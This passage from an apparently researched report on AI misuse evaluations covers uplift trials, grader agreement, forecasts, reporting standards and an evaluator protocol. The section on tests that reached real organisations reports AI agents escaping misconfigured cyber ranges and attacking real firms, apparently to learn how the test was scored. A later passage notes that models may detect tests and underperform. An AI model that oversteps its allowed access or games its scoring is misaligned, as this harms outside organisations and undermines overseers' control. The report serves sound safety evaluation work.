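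The brief draws on experts' views and existing research, including Lee and colleagues' study, so it doesn't add independent evidence that agents increase biological risk. It predicts that agents will soon coordinate several biological tools across larger parts of a project, and notes that some laboratories are becoming more automated and open to remote users. These changes could make whole-pathway tests more practical. If an agent could control laboratory equipment, testers could give it a harmless project and measure whether it finished, much as they do on a cyber range. They would still need other evidence about acquiring dangerous materials and about dissemination, because a harmless project wouldn't cover those steps.

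### Tests that reached real organisations

A cyber range is safe only if the model can't attack anything outside it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, which dated back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI had a larger failure between July 11 and 13, when agents in one of its cyber tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI determined on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

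Nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations, so the incidents aren't examples of misuse. They show that models can break into some real systems, which tests on ranges can't establish. But outsiders can't calculate a success rate from a few disclosed incidents, because they don't know how many other runs tried to reach real systems and failed. Developers could help by publishing the total number of runs they reviewed. AISI did this in an account of an incident in its own testing, which covered 122 runs with seven models on two ranges.

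The incidents also show that testers can't rely on a model to stay within the exercise, or on a single barrier to keep it there. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, a sensible precaution for any model that might be able to attack real systems. A set-up error in Zero Energy gave the models access that AISI had not intended, even though outside specialists had helped build the range and review its design. A second barrier should therefore hold if the first one fails, and someone outside the range should be able to detect an escape and stop the test immediately. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its agents as the likely source.

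Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but can make the model look less capable, because real attackers can look things up and download software. Testers can reduce this effect by giving the model offline copies of the material it would normally use. They also have to protect the scoring system, because a model that found out how the test was scored might get credit for an attack it didn't carry out. For this reason, testers should read the records of successful runs as carefully as those of failed ones.

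## Checking whether a pathway estimate can be trusted

Testers can run a cyberattack on a cyber range to see whether it works, but nobody can check an estimate of biological risk directly, because the test would be a biological attack. Evaluators have to rely on indirect checks, each of which tests only part of the reasoning behind an estimate.

### Does the substitute task stand for the dangerous one?

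*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for uplift studies, recommends validating substitute tasks by how similar they are to the dangerous ones. An evaluator could list the skills, equipment, time and decisions that each task requires and see what the substitute leaves out. Specialists can make this comparison on paper.

Specialists should judge how realistic a trial's tasks are before the trial begins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One suggested asking specialists in advance how well the tasks represent the real work, and recording what people expect the results to mean. Someone who already knows that most participants failed can too easily decide that the task was unrealistic.

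Specialists can also be wrong about difficulty. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but novices found most of the laboratory work much harder than expected and cell culture much easier. If experts misjudged harmless tasks that people do every day, their judgments of how such tasks compare with one that nobody is allowed to try deserve even less confidence.

A better check is whether people who succeed at the substitute also succeed at something closer to the dangerous task. Researchers could give the same participants several separate tasks and then one long harmless project in which each stage uses the product of the last. If success at the separate tasks didn't predict success at the project, the separate tasks would be a poor guide to a whole pathway. If it did, that would be encouraging, but even the hardest harmless project would still differ from the dangerous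 one.

The choice of stage also matters. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends measuring bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. That is a sensible use of a limited budget if the evaluator has found the real bottleneck. But a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on others.

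### Do the graders agree?

In Amazon's planning trial, Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert if two scores for a plan differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability estimate. They then averaged all the scores.

Bringing in a third expert only when two estimates are many percentage points apart works better for likely events than for unlikely ones. If one expert gives a plan a 1% chance of success and another gives it 29%, the gap is only 28 points, so nobody else reviews the plan and its score is the average, 15%. Yet one expert thinks success is 29 times as likely as the other does. A rule for rare events should also use the ratio between the estimates. A third estimate doesn't always resolve the disagreement. Scores of 5%, 10% and 60% average 25%, which none of the three experts believes.

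Studies should therefore report how often graders agreed, with a correction for chance. If two graders each passed 10% of plans at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, because both would fail most plans. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Graders who agreed on 90% of these plans would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

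In biology, the trial's technical panel put the average chance that plans made with the model would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while the operational panel put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below their 4% threshold. The higher figure was almost five times the threshold. Both panels estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed, so the result depended on which panel the researchers believed. Using the lower figure would have made sense if each panel had judged only its own part of the plan, since both the science and the operation have to work.

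Graders could agree perfectly and still be wrong if they shared a mistaken belief. Organisers could test their accuracy by mixing in harmless plans that had already been carried out, such as plans from a laboratory trial. Graders who couldn't tell which of these plans had succeeded would be hard to trust on dangerous ones.

### Do cheap tests predict expensive ones?

In an essay that METR published in February 2026, Righetti reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3 and several other leading models, but the trial detected no uplift in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a large uplift on computer tasks.

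Researchers can't use these results to convert benchmark scores into laboratory uplift, because the studies used different people and tasks. To find a conversion rate, they would need both a benchmark score and a trial result for each of several models. The Active Site trial provides at most one such pair, and its result can't be cleanly attributed to a single model because participants could switch between models.

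Suppose trials of six models showed that uplift rose steadily with the benchmark score. A developer would then have some reason to estimate a seventh model's uplift from its benchmark score. But the relationship could fail near the top of the scale, where scores stop rising even if models keep becoming more useful. It could also change if the seventh model came with better tools or was easier for beginners to use.

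Low scores are easier to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting test results, gives an invented example in which a developer commits in advance to how it will interpret scores on a multiple-choice test. A score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model had it. This is a good use of an inexpensive test, but it no longer helps once models outperform the experts.

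### Did forecasters predict the Active Site result?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, the trial's last month. The forecasters therefore answered after the trial had begun but before the results were available. Hong and colleagues had made their own assumptions earlier, when planning the trial.

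The table shows the expected share of people completing all three core tasks. The forecasts are medians, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Who made the prediction | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, for planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
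| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

All three groups of forecasters expected too many successes and too much help from the models. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but the virologists came closest on the ratio of success rates with and without a model, because they thought novices would do well even without one. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. None of the differences between forecaster types that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

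How badly the forecasts failed depends on whether they are judged by differences or ratios. Even the superforecasters' prediction of an eight-point difference lies outside the trial's 95% confidence interval, which ended at 6.9 points. But the interval for the ratio was wide enough to include every ratio in the table.

Many inputs to risk models are expert guesses about what novices can do, and here experts guessed too high for both groups. An evaluator could collect forecasts for several harmless trials and give more weight to the most accurate forecasters, although skill at predicting laboratory work might not carry over to predicting attacks.

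Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

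They were also asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the expected risk. That is plausible, because the total includes accidents and attacks by experts, and helping novices would barely change the risk from either.

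The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. They may have converged because they had seen one another's answers, so the agreement doesn't show that they had become more accurate. If the true chance of an outbreak in 2028 is about 0.2%, a year without one will be almost no evidence of whose estimate was right.

### Do the estimates fit past attempts?

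Gupta and colleagues used records of real plots to decide when a plan was reliable enough to worry about. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they used a database of incidents involving non-state actors and counted plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The share of these plots that led to use became the threshold for delivery. The share that caused at least 100 casualties was meant to be the threshold for mass casualties. For nuclear material, they used known thefts and transfers.

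| Type of weapon | Past cases | Threshold for delivery | Threshold for mass casualties | Average for plans made with the model (delivery, mass casualties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots: 214 led to use, 11 caused 100 or more casualties | 55% | 3% | 11%, 11% |
| Biological | 89 plots: 23 led to use, none caused 100 or more | 26% | 4% | 7%, 2.6% |
| Radiological | 42 plots: 3 led to use, none caused 100 or more | 7% | 2% | 23%, 21% |
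| Nuclear | 23 thefts or transfers: material still missing in 4 | 17% | – | 8% |

The averages come from whichever panel of experts gave the lower figure. Only the radiological plans exceeded both thresholds.

No biological or radiological plot had caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues estimated the rates from less severe attacks. They got 4% for biological plots, from four that had caused at least ten casualties, and 2% for radiological plots, from one that had caused 50. They call both figures reasonable upper bounds. But finding no 100-casualty attacks among 42 radiological plots is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so 2% isn't a statistical upper bound. The threshold for radiological delivery is also uncertain, because three cases out of 42 give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The radiological plans exceeded even these higher figures, so the small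 number of cases alone doesn't explain the result.

A larger problem is that researchers know about only some of the attempts. People who quietly give up rarely appear in a database, which makes plots look more successful than they are. Gupta and colleagues also left out vague early plots for which there was too little evidence of intent. Nuclear records may have the opposite bias, because they would omit any successful theft that nobody noticed.

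The people behind past plots may also differ from the novices in the trial. Some may have had training or accomplices, and most probably had more than six hours to plan. This makes the 55% threshold for chemical delivery very hard to reach. A model could raise novices' average chance from 11% to 50% and still fall below it.

Past attacks may be more useful for testing the graders. Of the 214 chemical plots that led to use, 11 (about 5%) caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts' estimates for the chemical plans averaged 11% both for delivery and for mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivery would harm at least 100 people. The rates needn't match, because the trial's scenario called for that many victims and many real attackers may have had smaller aims, but a 20-fold gap still needs an explanation before anyone relies on the graders' percentages.

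### What can distort a human trial

Checks on the final number won't help much if the trial behind it was misleading. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues covered 16 studies, seven of them at least partly about misuse. The researchers didn't expect three of the studies to be published, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The interviews are therefore a good guide to what can go wrong in these studies, but not to how often it does.

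Weak use of the model is one of the hardest problems. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Weak use is realistic if the evaluator wants to know how ordinary beginners would do today, but it leads to an underestimate of what people could do after years of practice with AI. One of the interviewed researchers complained that studies often confuse these two questions.

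Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. This is more likely than in a drug trial, where patients would have to get hold of an experimental drug. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. If 10% of a control group got the full benefit of a model, the measured difference would shrink by only 10%, so four occasional users couldn't have hidden a large effect. Undisclosed use is harder to rule out, so some researchers offer an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

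Models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. Everyone in the group with models got them at the same time, so the comparison was still fair, but the result describes a changing set of models. Unannounced changes are worse: one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until a trial ends. The result would still become outdated as newer models came out, so reports should always give the date and version of the model.

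A result for novices may not apply to experts or other actors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggested that randomly assigning about 100 experts would deal with their wide range of ability. Random assignment would keep that range from systematically favouring one group. But if half the experts succeeded without a model, a trial with 50 people in each group would reliably detect an improvement only if at least about 76% succeeded with one.

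The model may also detect that it is being tested. It might then give less help than it could, or give more because it infers that nobody will be harmed. Hiding the model's name from participants, as Amazon did, doesn't prevent this, because the requests themselves can reveal the test. Evaluators can vary the test's wording and setting, check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use. None of these checks proves that the model would behave the same way with a real attacker, since it may detect a test without mentioning it.

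### The model's capability and the deployed system's risk

An evaluator needs to know how much a model could help without safeguards, and how much an attacker could get from the version on sale. In a simple model, the second depends on s, the chance that the attacker gets full help despite the safeguards:

Chance of success = s × chance with full help + (1 − s) × chance without the model

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with full help. If the safeguards fail 10% of the time, the overall chance is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.2%. The model triples the chance of success without its safeguards, but raises it by only a fifth with them. (These figures are invented, and real safeguards may also let through partial help.)

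The distinction matters most when s changes. If someone steals the model's files or the developer publishes them, s could suddenly rise close to 1. A developer that had tested only the protected version wouldn't know how much the risk had increased. A persistent attacker may also get past the safeguards more often than a tester who makes a few attempts, so the estimate of s needs its own check.

### How much to publish

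Outsiders can't judge any of these checks without knowing how the developer ran the test, but a detailed account of a test about weapons could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 reporting criteria. Under these criteria, a report should state which safeguards were active, how closely human graders agreed, and what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

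Developers may leave hazardous details out of the public version without losing points if they confirm that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which provides a statement about them. This is a reasonable compromise because most readers need the sample size, baseline and error range, but very few need the questions. Readers do have to trust the independent party, so its statement should explain what it checked and include any objections it had.

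Early reports fell well short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 23 of the criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were each partly met by at least one report for some test, but the reports met far fewer for any single test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's report at least partly met no more than five of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and Claude Opus 4's no more than 11 of 23. Because different reports met different criteria, developers could improve their reports a lot by copying one another's best practice.

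McCaslin and colleagues say that a report on a badly flawed test can meet their reporting standard if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was good or the model is safe. The first version of the standard covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Reports on human trials need further details, such as how much training participants had and whether the control group used AI.

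### What trials cost and how often to run them

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. In his METR essay, Righetti compares this with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thinks the main shortage is people who can run such trials well, not money.

Developers usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check the benchmarks that developers use for every release. This would suit a model that the developer can still restrict if a later trial finds a problem, but not an open-weight model or one whose risks would be unacceptable even for a few months.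 He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

His proposal is sensible, but it may cost more than he suggests. He says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. That is true if participants can choose between models, but measuring each model's uplift separately would require another group for each one. Groups the size of Active Site's would also be too small to detect the change that forecasters expect. After seeing the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. By the sample-size formula in the section on laboratory trials, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 650 people per group.

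Smaller trials could still detect a large change, and results from several trials that use the same tasks could be combined. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating and refining its study.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator could carry out the checks in this order:

1. **State the decision.** Name the actor, scenario, baseline and level of harm, and say which results would lead to a delay, stronger safeguards or release.
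2. **Map the pathway.** List the stages and the alternative routes, mark the likely bottlenecks, and record which parts no test will cover.
3. **Choose and check the substitute tasks.** Ask outside specialists what each task leaves out before anyone has seen a result.
4. **Run a pilot without the model.** Use the success rate to set the difficulty and calculate how many participants the trial needs.
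5. **Register the plan and collect forecasts.** Fix the main outcome, the analysis and the thresholds before the first participant starts. Ask forecasters for both groups' success rates, not just the difference between them.
6. **Fix the model version and test it in two forms.** Use the version without safeguards to measure capability, and have a separate team try to get past the safeguards on the version for release.
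7. **Run the trial.** Train participants, assign them randomly, block AI in the control group, and record how people use the model and where they stop.
8. **Grade without knowing the groups.** Measure agreement between graders, include harmless plans with known outcomes, and report each panel's estimates separately.
9. **Combine the stages.** Use success rates for people who have completed the earlier stages, keep different types of actor separate, and carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate.
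10. **Compare the estimate with other evidence.** Set it beside the benchmarks, the forecasts and past attempts. Investigate any large mismatch, and publish the original estimate along with any revision.
11. **Get an outside review and publish.** Give the reviewer the full record, and publish everything except the details that could help an attacker.
12. **Set an expiry date.** Repeat the cheap tests for every new model, and repeat the trial when those tests, new tools or changes in how people use AI make the old result doubtful.
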